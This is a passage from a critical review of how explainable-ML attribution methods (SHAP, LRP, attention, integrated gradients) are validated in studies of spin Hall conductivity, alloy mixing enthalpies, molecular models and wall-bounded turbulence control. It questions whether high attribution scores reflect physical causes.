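The orbital descriptors were near the top of the SHAP ranking. A low share of p electrons tended to raise the predicted SHC, and this descriptor stayed near the top in all 20 repetitions on resampled training data. Heavy elements such as platinum, bismuth and tantalum also ranked high. This makes physical sense because the spin Hall effect depends on the coupling between an electron's spin and its motion, which is stronger in heavier atoms.

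The hypothesis came from the local scores. The p-electron share got large positive scores in compounds with platinum and smaller ones in compounds with other heavy elements. Mahshook and Banerjee also show three training compounds, all with heavy elements but no platinum, whose SHC the forest underestimated by more than 900. They concluded that the p-electron share had partly become a marker for platinum, which dominates the high values in this dataset.

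To test this, they shuffled the p-electron share among the platinum compounds. The slope of the predicted SHC against this share fell from 3.7 to 0.53 on the transformed scale used for training. They found the same link with platinum in the Gaussian process, so they predicted that both models would underestimate compounds with a high SHC and no platinum.

Each step has other possible explanations. The platinum fraction is already a separate input to the forest, so a low p-electron share isn't needed as a marker for platinum. A low share also can't identify platinum, because iridium, osmium and tungsten atoms have no valence p electrons either. The scores may reflect an interaction in which a low share raises the prediction more when platinum is present. SHAP would split the effect of that interaction between the two inputs.

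The three underestimated compounds are also weak evidence. In a later screening of about 40,000 compositions, 87% of those with a heavy element contained no platinum. If the training data have a similar mix and the large errors are unrelated to platinum, three such compounds would all lack platinum about two times in three. The chance is lower if platinum is more common among compounds with a high SHC.

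The drop in slope suggests that most of the trend came from other inputs that vary with the p-electron share. These include platinum content but also the shares of s, d and f electrons, because the four shares add up to one. Shuffling only the p share produces descriptors that no real formula could have, like the concrete mixes that overfill a cubic metre. Shuffling the share among iridium compounds in the same way would have shown whether the drop is specific to platinum compounds.

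### The DFT results

Mahshook and Banerjee ran new DFT calculations for six compounds. The table compares the forest's predictions with the highest SHC that DFT gave over a range of electron energies. They consider this maximum the right match for the training labels.

| Compound | Contains platinum | Forest | DFT | DFT divided by forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPt₈ | yes | 1,452 | 1,393 | 0.96 |
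| BiPt | yes | 814 | 1,229 | 1.5 |
| LiIr | no | 1,141 | 1,826 | 1.6 |
| HgOsPb₂ | no | 717 | 2,703 | 3.8 |
| HfC | no | 695 | 120 | 0.17 |
| K₂Pb₂O₃ | no | 11 | 85 | 7.7 |

The team's main result is that the SHC of HgOsPb₂ calculated with DFT is nearly four times the model's prediction. The compound is so unstable that it would probably be hard to make, but that does not affect the test. The team used BiPt and K₂Pb₂O₃ as controls, one with a high SHC and one with a low SHC, and expected the model to be reliable for both.

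The BiPt control is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Mahshook and Banerjee report agreement within 8%, but they use the highest SHC close to the Fermi level (the energy up to which electrons fill the available states), which is 883. On the measure they use for the other comparisons, the forest underestimated BiPt by about as much as it underestimated LiIr, which has no platinum. K₂Pb₂O₃ has a low SHC, as predicted, and the large ratio in the table comes from a difference of only 74.

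HfC is also a heavy-element compound without platinum, and the forest overestimated its spin Hall conductivity almost sixfold. The team discusses it separately, as a probable error in the training data, but any assessment of the model on such compounds should include it.

### Shrinkage towards the average

A regressor that can't distinguish between some compounds will predict a value close to their average, which is too low for the highest in the group and too high for the lowest. This shrinkage is strongest where data are sparse, as they are for high SHC. More than half of the compositions in the dataset have an SHC below 200, and only 25 of the 1,503 in the test set reach 1,000.

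Transforming the target probably makes the problem worse. Mahshook and Banerjee used a Box–Cox transformation, one of a family of power functions that includes the logarithm, to reduce underestimation of the highest values. But suppose a tree groups three compounds with SHC values of 200, 500 and 2,700, which average 1,133. If the tree averages their logarithms and converts back, it predicts only 646.

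The team's screening shows how strong the shrinkage is. Four of the 1,503 test compositions have an SHC of at least 2,000. At that rate, the 40,000 screened compositions would include about a hundred, although the two sets may differ. The forest predicted none above 2,000, so it underestimated any compound in that set with an SHC of 2,703, with or without platinum. The Gaussian process even underestimated platinum itself, predicting 835.

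HgOsPb₂ was also not a blind test, because Zhang and colleagues had listed it in 2019, along with LiIr, among eleven materials with an SHC comparable to platinum's or higher. Almost any model is likely to underestimate a compound already known for an extreme value. That list could serve as a fairer test, because four of the eleven materials contain platinum. All eleven have extreme values, so shrinkage should affect both groups. If the forest underestimated the seven materials without platinum much more than the four with it, that would support the platinum hypothesis, provided that neither group was better represented in the training data.

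Missing structural information could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues found that materials with a very high SHC tend to have many mirror planes, because mirror symmetry protects crossings between electron bands that contribute strongly to the effect. A chemical formula doesn't specify the crystal's symmetry. Whatever the forest has learned about p electrons, it might therefore underestimate the SHC of HgOsPb₂ because it can't distinguish the compound's crystal structure from less favourable ones.

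Mahshook and Banerjee argue that the link with platinum must come from the descriptors and the data, since a forest and a Gaussian process work so differently and still agree. That is reasonable, but the agreement is not conclusive, because shrinkage and missing structural information would affect both models. The Gaussian process's confidence score did not reveal the problem either. It was 0.87 for both HgOsPb₂ and VPt₈, although the forest predicted VPt₈ to within 4%.

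### Reranking the test set

Another of the team's experiments distinguishes better between the two explanations. Shrinkage lowers high predictions but should leave their order mostly unchanged. A specific bias against platinum-free compounds would also lower their rank, and raising their predictions should correct the ranking.

Mahshook and Banerjee multiplied the predictions for platinum-free compounds containing any of ten other heavy elements by a fixed factor and ranked the test set again. They then counted how many of the 25 compounds with an SHC of at least 1,000 appeared near the top:

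| Position in the ranking | Original | Factor 1.2 | Factor 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Top 50 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Top 100 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Top 150 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Top 200 | 20 | 21 | 21 |

The correction recovered two more compounds in the top 150 and one more in the top 200. With a threshold of 500 instead, it made the results worse from the top 100 onwards. At thresholds of 1,500 and 2,000, the forest already found nearly all of the qualifying compounds (seven and four, respectively), as expected if it mostly ranks compounds correctly but predicts the wrong magnitudes.

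One compound, KBa₂Re, does fit the team's account. Its SHC is 1,343, but the forest predicted 433, and a factor of 1.4 lifted it into the top 100. Another high-SHC compound dropped out at the same time, so the number of high-SHC compounds in the top 100 did not change.

The team used the same test set to choose the factors and measure their effect, so even the small gains may be overstated. They acknowledge this and decline to recommend the correction as a screening method, but still conclude that the bias is real and has a detectable effect. One or two compounds out of 25 are weak evidence for that, especially if the bias is supposed to explain a nearly fourfold error.

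### The label for hafnium carbide

Mahshook and Banerjee also used their method to look for errors in the training data. The dataset gives hafnium carbide (HfC) an SHC of 3.62, while the forest predicted 695. Their DFT calculation gave 120, so the label appeared to be too low by a factor of about 30, though the prediction was also far too high.

The gap between the prediction and the label drew attention to HfC, and finding such a gap requires no attribution. The team says only that the high prediction was "presumably" due to hafnium, a heavy element. They also argue that other models trained on the dataset inherit the error and offer no way to detect it. But anyone with a graph network could compare its predictions with the labels in the same way, ideally for compounds left out of training.

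The label may be correct, because SHC varies with electron energy. IFW Dresden's *Database of calculated Spin Hall conductivities (SHC)*, which covers 8,668 materials, lets users search separately by the value at the Fermi level and by the values within 500 millielectronvolts of it. The team's 120 is the highest value over a range of energies, so both numbers could be correct if 3.62 is the value exactly at the Fermi level. The choice of energies can make a large difference. For example, the highest SHC of K₂Pb₂O₃ is 85 over the full range but only 2.5 near the Fermi level.

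If the training labels are in fact values at the Fermi level, that also affects the comparison for HgOsPb₂. The highest value over a range can't be lower than the value at one point within it, so the comparison would tend to make the model's predictions look too low.

The two calculations may also have used different crystal structures. The Materials Project, a database of computed materials, has separate entries for hexagonal and cubic HfC. Repeating the calculation with the exact structure and energy used for the original label would show whether the label is wrong.

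Even careful calculations can differ widely. For W₃Ta, the SHC is 1,011 in the training data but 2,250 in a study of this type of compound. Mahshook and Banerjee count W₃Ta as another underestimated compound because the forest predicted 770, but the size of the error depends on which value is right.

One suspicious label also doesn't show how well the method finds errors. A team could recalculate the labels of the 20 compounds with the largest gaps between prediction and label, along with those of 20 compounds chosen at random. If the first group contained many more wrong labels, the gaps would be a useful guide to which compounds to recalculate.

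### A test that could separate the explanations

If the platinum hypothesis is correct, then among heavy-element compounds with the same predicted SHC, those without platinum should have a higher true SHC on average than those with it. This is a more specific prediction than that some platinum-free compounds are underestimated, and shrinkage alone doesn't predict this difference.

Mahshook and Banerjee could make a first check without new calculations, because all 1,503 test compositions already have DFT labels. They would group the heavy-element compounds by predicted SHC and, within each group, compare the model's errors for compounds with and without platinum. Grouping by prediction matters because selecting compounds with a high true SHC would favour those that the model underestimated.

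New DFT calculations could then test the result on compounds outside the dataset. The team could randomly draw 30 compounds with platinum and 30 with other heavy elements from the screened compositions, matching the two groups by predicted SHC. The team estimates that a full calculation takes about a thousand core-hours, so all 60 would take about 25 days on 100 cores. If the ratio of the DFT value to the prediction typically varies by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the estimated difference between the groups would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, which is precise enough to detect or rule out a typical fourfold bias.

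A difference between the groups would not show that the p-electron share causes it. To test that, the team could retrain the forest without the p-electron descriptors and see whether the difference gets smaller. They could also remove some of the high-SHC platinum compounds from the training data, which should weaken the link between platinum and the p-electron share. As a control, they would remove platinum-free compounds with equally high SHC in a separate run, since losing any high values would increase the shrinkage.

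## Alloy energies: testing a graph network's explanation by swapping atoms

The random forest in the spin Hall study took only chemical formulas as input, so it could not distinguish two crystals with the same composition. A graph network also takes in the arrangement of the atoms, so researchers can ask how much each atom contributes to a prediction. *Validating Graph Neural Network Feature Attribution Through Local Perturbations* (Tenorio and Chapman, November 2026) tested such contribution scores by swapping two atoms in a simulated alloy and recalculating the scores.

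### From neighbouring atoms to a prediction

A graph network treats each atom as a node and connects atoms that are closer than a cutoff distance. Each node starts with a list of numbers $h_i$ that encodes its element. Each layer then updates the list using the atom's neighbours:

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Big(W h_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j\in \mathcal N(i)} M\big(h_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond (its length, for example), $W$ and $M$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After one layer, an atom's numbers depend on its neighbours, and after two they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours. At the end, many networks convert each atom's numbers into a single contribution and add these up:

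$$\hat Y = \sum_i u\big(h_i^{(T)}\big).$$

According to *Dual-Level Atomic and Coordination Geometry Learning for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026), CGCNN was the first network to work directly on crystal graphs. ALIGNN added a second graph whose nodes are bonds and whose edges are the angles between them.

The contributions $u$ can serve directly as atom scores, or a post-hoc method such as LRP can trace the prediction back to atoms and bonds. Either way, an atom's score depends on its surroundings, so the same cobalt atom would get a different score next to other neighbours. An element's score is usually the sum of its atoms' scores.

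### One total, many ways to divide it

Physicists can calculate the total energy of a group of atoms, but no measurement gives one atom's share of it. *Decomposing Chemical Space* (2022) points out that there are infinitely many ways to divide such a quantity among the parts of a molecule. *A Hessian-Based Assessment of Atomic Forces for Training Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2021) calls the atomic energies inside these networks "just mathematical auxiliary quantities". The force on an atom, by contrast, is a physical quantity that researchers can compare with DFT calculations.

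Suppose every structure in a training set has equal numbers of A and B atoms, and its total energy is −10 eV per A–B pair. One network could assign −5 eV to each atom, and another could assign −8 eV to each A and −2 eV to each B. Both would predict every total energy correctly, but the second would make A look four times as important as B.

Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, measure how firmly the training data fix such a division. They force one atom's contribution away from its fitted value by an amount $\epsilon$, refit everything else and see how much the training loss rises:

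$$\mathcal L(\epsilon) = \mathcal L_0 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{LPR}\,\epsilon^2.$$

The coefficient LPR is the local prediction rigidity. For a linear model it is $1/(\mathbf x_k \mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf x_k^{\mathsf T})$, where $\mathbf x_k$ describes the atom's surroundings and $\mathbf C$ is the sum of $\mathbf X_A^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X_A$ over the training structures, with $\mathbf X_A$ the summed description of all atoms in structure $A$. In the A–B example, both rigidities are zero because an opposite change in B's energy can offset any change in A's. If each atom contributes a fixed energy and the dataset has just one A–B pair, adding a structure made of two A atoms raises the rigidity to 4 for A and 0.8 for B. Chong and colleagues found the same pattern in their toy models, where adding a structure with only one kind of atom made the contributions of both kinds more rigid. *Prediction rigidities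 for data-driven chemistry* (2024) extends the measure to neural networks.

High rigidity means that the data and the model leave little room for another division, but the division can still be physically wrong. To test whether it is right, researchers have to choose a definition of atomic energy. *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials* (2024) takes its definition from quantum theory and compares the resulting atomic energies with those from networks trained only on total energies. Smaller networks were more likely than larger ones to reproduce the quantum-theory values. But a network that divides the energy differently could still predict every total correctly.

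### The alloys and the network

Tenorio and Chapman studied alloys of cobalt, molybdenum, iron, nickel and copper. Iron, nickel and copper each make up 10% of the atoms, while cobalt makes up 15%, 35% or 55% and molybdenum the rest. They generated 500 random arrangements for each composition, selected a varied subset and calculated their energies with DFT, using 864-atom cells.

The target is the enthalpy of mixing, which is the energy of the alloy minus the energy of the two or three phases it could separate into:

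$$\Delta H_{\text{mix}} = E_{\text{alloy}} - \sum_i E_i.$$

A negative value means the alloy is stable against that separation. The input is a set of unconnected graphs, one for the alloy and one for each product phase. The team trained one network on 631 separations into two phases and another on 1,599 separations into three. Their average errors on test data were 14.3 and 7.7 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. There were 4,442 three-phase separations but at most 1,500 alloy structures, so the same alloys probably appear in both training and test data. The team deliberately overfitted the networks because they wanted to test the scores, not predictions for new alloys.

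The scores are built into the network. The team adds a constant to the target to make it positive, and the last layer produces only positive scores that add up to the shifted prediction. The team then sums the scores over all atoms of an element in the alloy and divides by the total for all five elements. They do the same for pairs and triplets of atoms. The paper calls this an ensemble ranking, but it describes only two trained networks, and each ranking comes from a single network.

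The constant acts as a reference value, so changing it changes the total divided among an alloy's features. With a constant of 1 eV per atom, the total is 0.293 eV for an alloy with an enthalpy of −0.707 and 1.197 eV for one with an enthalpy of 0.197. Positive scores also can't show whether an element stabilises or destabilises the alloy. Tenorio and Chapman suggest that restricting scores to positive values may make the rankings more stable, because features can't cancel each other out. But cancellation is part of the physics, because the enthalpy of mixing is itself a small difference between large energies.

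### Rankings that follow the number of atoms

Molybdenum had the highest score in the alloys with 15% cobalt. Cobalt's score overtook molybdenum's as the share of cobalt rose, and it was clearly the highest at 55% cobalt. The scores for iron, nickel and copper stayed low. Tenorio and Chapman conclude that the balance of cobalt and molybdenum controls stability.

However, each element's score is a sum over its atoms. If the network gave every atom the same score, molybdenum would get 55% of the total in the first group of alloys and cobalt 55% in the last, with 10% each for the other three elements. So we would expect the main trend even if the scores contained no chemical information. Dividing each element's score by its number of atoms would remove this effect.

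Some results depart from simple counting. In alloys with 55% cobalt, iron's score fell almost to zero for two-phase separations, while nickel and copper, which are just as common, kept intermediate scores. But because all the alloys contain equal amounts of iron and nickel, part of the score could shift from one to the other without changing any alloy's total. The product phases may limit this shift, since they can contain one element without the other. Calculating the rigidity of the iron and nickel scores would show how much they could still shift.

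The team also applied the three-phase network to two-phase separations. Its predictions were far off, but its element rankings resembled those of the network trained on that task. The team takes this as a sign that the rankings are robust, but it is at least as much a reason for caution, because if the rankings came from counting atoms, they would be similar for almost any network.

The hit rates, which measure how often a network correctly predicts whether the alloy is stable, also need careful interpretation. The three-phase network scored 92.1% on two-phase separations, but 92.13% of these have a favourable enthalpy, so always predicting "stable" would give the same score. The two-phase network scored 13.6% on three-phase separations, which matches the share with an unfavourable enthalpy. The three-phase network therefore probably predicted "stable" for nearly every two-phase separation,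 while the two-phase network predicted "unstable" for nearly every three-phase one.

### What the swaps test

For the main test, the team swapped a high-scoring cobalt atom with a low-scoring iron atom in an alloy with 55% cobalt, and with a low-scoring molybdenum atom in one with 35% cobalt. Swapping keeps the composition the same, so any change comes from the arrangement. They then reran the same network and averaged the score changes at each distance from the swapped atoms.

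The scores changed most at the swapped sites, falling where cobalt was removed and rising where it was added. The changes faded within two or three shells of neighbours. Two swaps in alloys that separate into two phases gave similar results. Tenorio and Chapman conclude that the scores capture an atom's local surroundings, not just the overall composition.

These score changes all come from the network, and DFT gives no atom scores to compare them with, so the test supports a claim only about the model. That claim is modest, because graph networks pass information between neighbours and an untrained one would probably show a similar decay. In the team's sampling step, an untrained graph network already separated alloys with different local arrangements, which suggests the same. Repeating the swaps on a network with random weights would show how much of the decay comes from training.

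DFT does provide the enthalpy before and after two of the swaps (in eV per atom):

| Swap | DFT before | DFT after | Network before | Network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt and iron, 55% cobalt | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Cobalt and molybdenum, 35% cobalt | −0.707 | −0.707 | −0.707 | −0.693 |

Tenorio and Chapman describe the network's predictions as only marginally affected. But for the first swap, DFT gives a change of +1 meV per atom, while the network predicts −22 meV per atom, which is much larger and has the wrong sign. Over 864 atoms, the network's change amounts to about −19 eV for exchanging two atoms, whereas removing one atom from pure cobalt and one from pure iron takes only about 9 eV in total. For the second swap, the network predicts a change of about +12 eV, while DFT shows no change to three decimal places.

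Two swaps are too few to calculate a correlation between scores and energy changes, and the paper doesn't report one. The network probably can't resolve the effect of a single swap, because an energy change of one electronvolt spread over 864 atoms is about 1 meV per atom, well below the network's typical error of 7.7 meV per atom.

Testing the explanation against the material would require many swaps and a clearer signal. In a 108-atom cell, the same 1 eV change would be about 9 meV per atom. The team could calculate the energy changes for 50 random swaps with DFT, compare them with the network's predictions, and check whether the scores before each swap help predict the DFT changes. This would connect the scores to an energy change, which has a physical definition that the energy of a single atom lacks.

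### Bonds in a molecule

The earlier molecular example, in which Letzgus and colleagues retrained an energy network with a reference value, has the same gap. Their version of LRP scores walks, which are paths through several atoms and bonds, and then adds up the scores for each atom or bond.

They checked the scores on 100 random molecules, where both networks scored double and triple bonds higher on average than single bonds, as chemists expect. They also checked whether the scores marked the stretched bond, and only the retrained network's scores clearly did.

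Both networks correctly predicted that stretching the bond makes the molecule less stable, but they disagreed about how much. Both had learned from relaxed molecules, so their small test errors are little evidence of accuracy on a stretched one. The paper gives no quantum-chemical value for the change. Calculating one would show which prediction is closer, but it would not validate the bond scores, because a correct total can be divided among the bonds in many ways. To check the scores, the team could compare them with the energy needed to break each bond, though this also includes the energy released as the fragments relax.

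### When explanation methods disagree about a molecule

Different methods often score the same molecule differently. *Comparative analysis of model-agnostic explanation methods in materials science* (2025) compares five methods on molecular fingerprints and finds large differences between their rankings. In the journal version, Przybyłowska, Neubauer and colleagues compare six methods and find SHAP highly effective. Counterfactual methods designed for chemistry, which look for similar molecules with different predictions, often missed important features. They recommend combining the rankings as a compromise, which may reduce the errors of individual methods but can't correct an error that most of them share.

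*Comparing explanations of molecular machine learning models generated with different methods* (2025) reports little agreement between Shapley values calculated with a general algorithm and those calculated with one designed for the model type, even for highly accurate predictions.

Such comparisons can't show which method is right unless the correct answer is known. *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* trains an accurate model to recognise chemical groups and finds that every tested method marks the correct atoms. This suggests that poor models cause much of the disagreement. But a trained model might recognise a group by a shortcut, so Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand. Each network detects one pattern of atoms, and none made a mistake when tested on millions of molecules.

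Most methods still failed to rank the pattern's atoms reliably above the others. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two popular methods designed for graph networks, mostly did no better than chance. Integrated gradients did best, but its success depended on how the network combined its atoms in the last step. It ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns with one version of this step, but for only one pattern with another. The network detected the patterns equally well with both versions, so an accurate model does not guarantee a correct explanation.

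The tasks for these networks are yes-or-no questions, as are all those in *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), another benchmark on which explanation methods failed at simple tasks. A similar test for regression could define the target as a known sum of atom contributions and set the network's weights by hand to calculate exactly that sum. A trained network might divide the total among the atoms differently.

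### Attention weights

Some networks contain numbers that look like ready-made explanations. An attention layer, for example, combines information from different parts of the input using positive weights that add up to one. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents attention as a way to identify influential elements, atoms and bonds.

But a part's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. If an output is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, with weights $\alpha$ of 0.7 and 0.3 and values $v$ of 0 and 10, the result is 3, all of it from the part with the smaller weight. In a deep network, earlier layers have also mixed information between positions, so a high weight on one atom may reflect its neighbours.

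Two studies with overlapping teams tested attention on almost the same artificial problem and got different results. Both generated curves with three peaks and trained a network to predict the height of one. In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues, 2025), attention located the right peak more precisely than SHAP. The correlation with the peak's true position was 0.97 for attention and 0.45 for SHAP, though only the SHAP scores also reflected the peak's height. In *SPEAR* (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026), ordinary attention spread over all three peaks, while SHAP picked out the right one. The networks turned attention into a prediction in different ways, so attention's success in one design is little reason to trust it in another.

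Slautin and colleagues then predicted the electrical switching behaviour of lead titanate films from small image patches. They had no known answer to check the attention weights against, so they compared them with SHAP and established physics. For some properties, attention and SHAP both gave more weight to the centre of the patch, which makes sense because the probe sat there. This agreement is reassuring, but a network could learn to favour the centre without learning how the material switches.

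Raghavan and colleagues tried to improve attention by penalising weights that differ sharply between neighbouring positions and by controlling how concentrated the weights are. They tested this on networks that predict the position of the second peak in X-ray diffraction patterns from thin films. In the ordinary network, attention and SHAP both followed the strongest peaks. With the penalties, both concentrated on the second peak, which the team considers the correct explanation.

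The ordinary network's explanation may also have been correct. In a cubic crystal, the spacing of the atoms determines the positions of all the peaks, so a network can predict the second peak's position from any other peak and doesn't have to use the second peak itself, even though that peak defined the target. The penalties may have produced a different model instead of a better explanation of the same one. Moving only the second peak in a measured pattern and running both networks again would show how much each relies on it.

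*SAGE-Net* (2026) includes a check of this kind for a network that takes written descriptions of crystals as input along with their structures. The study compares the attention on each type of word with the effect of masking it. It also replaces the words that name the structure type while leaving the crystal unchanged. This shifts the predictions, and restoring the original words reverses the shift. The result is direct evidence that the predictions depend on those words, but editing a description doesn't change a real crystal's properties.

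## Turbulent flow: from an important region to a claim of discovery

Researchers who simulate a turbulent flow know its governing equations, so they can change the flow itself and compute what happens next. Rewording the description of a crystal, by contrast, changes only the network's prediction. Turbulence is therefore a good subject for testing whether high attribution scores point to causes. Several studies since 2023 have used such scores to identify the most important parts of a flow, and one used them to reduce drag.

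### Coherent structures near a wall

When air or water flows past a wall, the fluid touching the wall stands still, and the speed rises steeply with distance from it. In most practical flows, the fluid near the wall is turbulent. Irregular motions carry slow fluid away from the wall and fast fluid towards it, which increases friction. Researchers often study this in a channel between two flat plates, where a computer can solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow on a very fine grid. They subtract the average flow and work with the velocity fluctuations: $u$ along the channel, $v$ away from the wall and $w$ sideways.

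Researchers usually give distances and times near the wall in viscous units, which depend on the fluid's viscosity and the friction at the wall. The friction Reynolds number is half the channel's height, measured in viscous units. Higher values mean a wider range of eddy sizes.

Researchers have long recognised organised regions, called coherent structures, within the irregular motion. Streaks are long strips of unusually slow or fast fluid. Vortices are regions where rotation dominates. Q events are regions where the product $uv$ is unusually large in magnitude. Most of them are ejections, which lift slow fluid from the wall, or sweeps, which bring fast fluid down. The average of $-uv$, times the density, is the Reynolds shear stress, the rate at which turbulence carries momentum towards the wall. In the usual account, vortices create streaks, which become unstable and break down into new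 vortices.

### Scoring structures by their effect on a forecast

In *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (2023), Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network on simulated states of a channel with a friction Reynolds number of 125. The network takes the velocity fluctuations at every grid point and predicts them five viscous times later, with an error of about 2%. They treated each Q event as one feature, which gave about 150 features per state, and removed an event by setting the fluctuations inside it to zero. They estimated SHAP scores from over 2,000 random combinations of Q events for each state.

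Ejections received 75% of the total score and sweeps 22%. But ejections are the largest structures, so the team divided each structure's score by its volume and added up the results for each class. Sweeps then received 44% and ejections 42%. This sum gives a small structure as much weight as a large one, so the percentages partly depend on how many structures each class contains.

A structure's total SHAP score rose with its contribution to the Reynolds shear stress, mainly because larger structures have more of both. Per unit volume, the two were essentially uncorrelated, and the highest-scoring structures did not necessarily contribute the most stress. A second network, trained on measurements from a water tank at a friction Reynolds number of 1,377, gave a similar result. Cremades and colleagues conclude that the SHAP score is a more objective measure of importance than the contribution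 to the stress.

### Explaining an error instead of a prediction

In the earlier cases, attribution divided up a prediction, such as a strength in MPa. The turbulence scores divide up the network's forecasting error,

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|F(x)_i - y_i\big|^2,$$

where $x$ is the current state, $F(x)$ the forecast, $y$ the true next state and $N$ the number of grid points. The true next state stays fixed when the method alters the input. An "important" structure is therefore one whose removal makes this network's forecast worse (or better, since the team uses absolute values). This choice is practical, because a separate explanation for each of the millions of predicted velocities would be unreadable.

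It also largely determines the sum of the scores. By completeness, this sum is $L(x) - L(x')$, where $x'$ is the reference state without fluctuations. The first term is close to zero because the network is accurate. If the network predicts no fluctuations when its input has none, the second term is the average squared fluctuation in the true next state. The scores then mostly divide the energy of the next state's fluctuations among the structures of the current state.

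In five viscous times a near-wall streak moves about 55 viscous lengths downstream, so much of the forecasting task is probably just shifting the pattern. If a network did only this, in a flow where nothing else happened, deleting a structure would leave an error equal to the square of the deleted fluctuations. Each structure's score would then be proportional to its fluctuation energy.

Suppose two equally large ejections have different velocity fluctuations, the first with $u=-4$ and $v=1$ and the second with $u=-2.5$ and $v=2$. The second has more Reynolds stress (5 against 4), but the first has more energy (17 against 10.25) and gets the higher score. The mismatch between scores and Reynolds stress can therefore appear even if a network has learned nothing about how structures develop. The real network may well have learned something about how they develop, but the mismatch is not evidence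 that it has.

Deleting a structure also tends to create an impossible flow, in which fluid appears or vanishes at the structure's edges. The network's training data included no such states, just as a concrete model's training data include no cubic metre holding more material than can fit. The main trends did hold when the team only weakened $u$ and $v$ inside a structure to just below the threshold for a Q event.

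### A score for every grid point

In *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*, Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024) scored each velocity component at each of 22 million grid points instead of using Q events. They used gradient SHAP with the average flow as the only reference state, which makes it equivalent to integrated gradients. They then marked the regions where the combined score was more than twice its typical value at that distance from the wall.

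About 60% of the marked volume lay inside Q events. Between 10 and 50 viscous lengths from the wall, almost 90% lay inside streaks. The overlap with vortices was only about 20% near the centre of the channel. The team describes the method as the first to identify the most important regions "globally and objectively".

The method avoids earlier definitions of a structure but requires other choices, such as the forecast time, error measure, reference state and threshold. The team accepts that a longer forecast, or a prediction of friction at the wall, might highlight different regions. The prediction target does seem to matter. *Explainable deep learning reveals the physical mechanisms behind the turbulent kinetic energy equation* (2026) applies SHAP to predictions of terms in the turbulent kinetic energy budget, such as production and dissipation, and finds that classical structures barely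 align with the resulting regions.

### Using the scores to reduce drag

*Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues, 2025) used the scores to train a controller. In the simulations, every grid point on the wall can blow or suck a little fluid, depending on $u$ and $v$ measured 15 viscous lengths above it. The team trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts them to earn a higher reward. They compared four rewards: lower friction, weaker Q events, weaker streaks and lower SHAP scores. A second network estimated the SHAP scores from the velocities, because computing them directly would have been too slow. The team also compared these controllers with opposition control, an older rule that blows or sucks against the vertical motion above the wall.

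The team trained the controllers in a small channel and then applied them, without retraining, to a larger channel, to the larger channel at a higher Reynolds number, and to a boundary layer on a flat plate. The table shows the drag reduction in each flow:

| Reward | Small channel (training) | Larger channel | Higher Reynolds number | Boundary layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower SHAP scores | 37.4% | 33.7% | 23.5% | 32% |
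| Lower friction | 36.5% | 31.9% | 22.5% | 8% |
| Weaker Q events | 36.2% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 8% |
| Weaker streaks | 34.4% | 20.9% | 16.5% | 0.05% |
| None (opposition control) | 28.1% | 22.9% | 13.3% | 15% |

The SHAP-trained controller also needed half as much power as the one trained on friction. In the larger channel, the net saving after subtracting the power used was 30.6% for the SHAP reward and 25.9% for the friction reward.

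This is an impressive engineering result, but it compares single controllers. For each reward, the team kept the best controller from several training runs, chosen by its performance from one starting state. The averages over 150 starting states in the larger channel reliably measure how these controllers perform, but not how much the results would change if training were repeated. The gap of 1.8 percentage points between the SHAP and friction rewards in that channel could therefore be due to chance in training. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap of 24 points in the boundary layer.

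### Does successful control reveal a cause?

Beneitez and colleagues say that their approach captures causal relationships and targets the features that sustain turbulence. Their simulations show that this pattern of blowing and sucking reduces drag, but not that high-scoring regions cause the drag. A controller rewarded for reducing those regions could lower drag even if they are only a side effect of what causes it, just as a fire crew rewarded for reducing smoke would learn to put out fires.

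Their explanation for the success of the SHAP reward doesn't require the scores to identify causes either. They suggest that the scores work as reward shaping, which means replacing the real goal with one that is easier to learn from. To illustrate this, they trained programs to find high ground in a fixed two-dimensional landscape with many small peaks. Programs rewarded with SHAP scores reached higher ground on average than programs rewarded directly for height, which tended to get stuck on minor peaks. The scores couldn't have helped by identifying a mechanism, because nothing in this landscape changes over time.

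The controller may also have succeeded because high scores go with strong fluctuations. The team expects lower SHAP scores to mean weaker fluctuations, and the average flow cannot sustain turbulence without fluctuations. Training a controller to reduce the total fluctuation energy, $u^2+v^2+w^2$, could settle whether this explains the success. The streak reward comes close to this and did worst among the trained controllers, which counts against the explanation. But it leaves out $v$, and the controller trained on it made the vertical fluctuations stronger.

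The team concedes that SHAP scores generally reflect correlation, but argues that they reflect causes when a model learns from detailed, time-resolved data. This argument has some merit, because the network receives the whole velocity field and so avoids the problem of unrecorded variables that affects concrete databases. But velocities at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, and a network can predict accurately while using one point as a proxy for another. The fact that the input came first doesn't show which point the later flow depended on.

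### High- and low-speed pairs on a wing

A later paper, *Unveiling wing turbulence dynamics through explainable deep learning* (Molina-Casino, Cremades and colleagues, 2026), cites the control result as settled evidence that the high-scoring regions are "physically meaningful rather than merely statistical". It applies the grid-point method to a simulated wing, where the flow slows towards the trailing edge.

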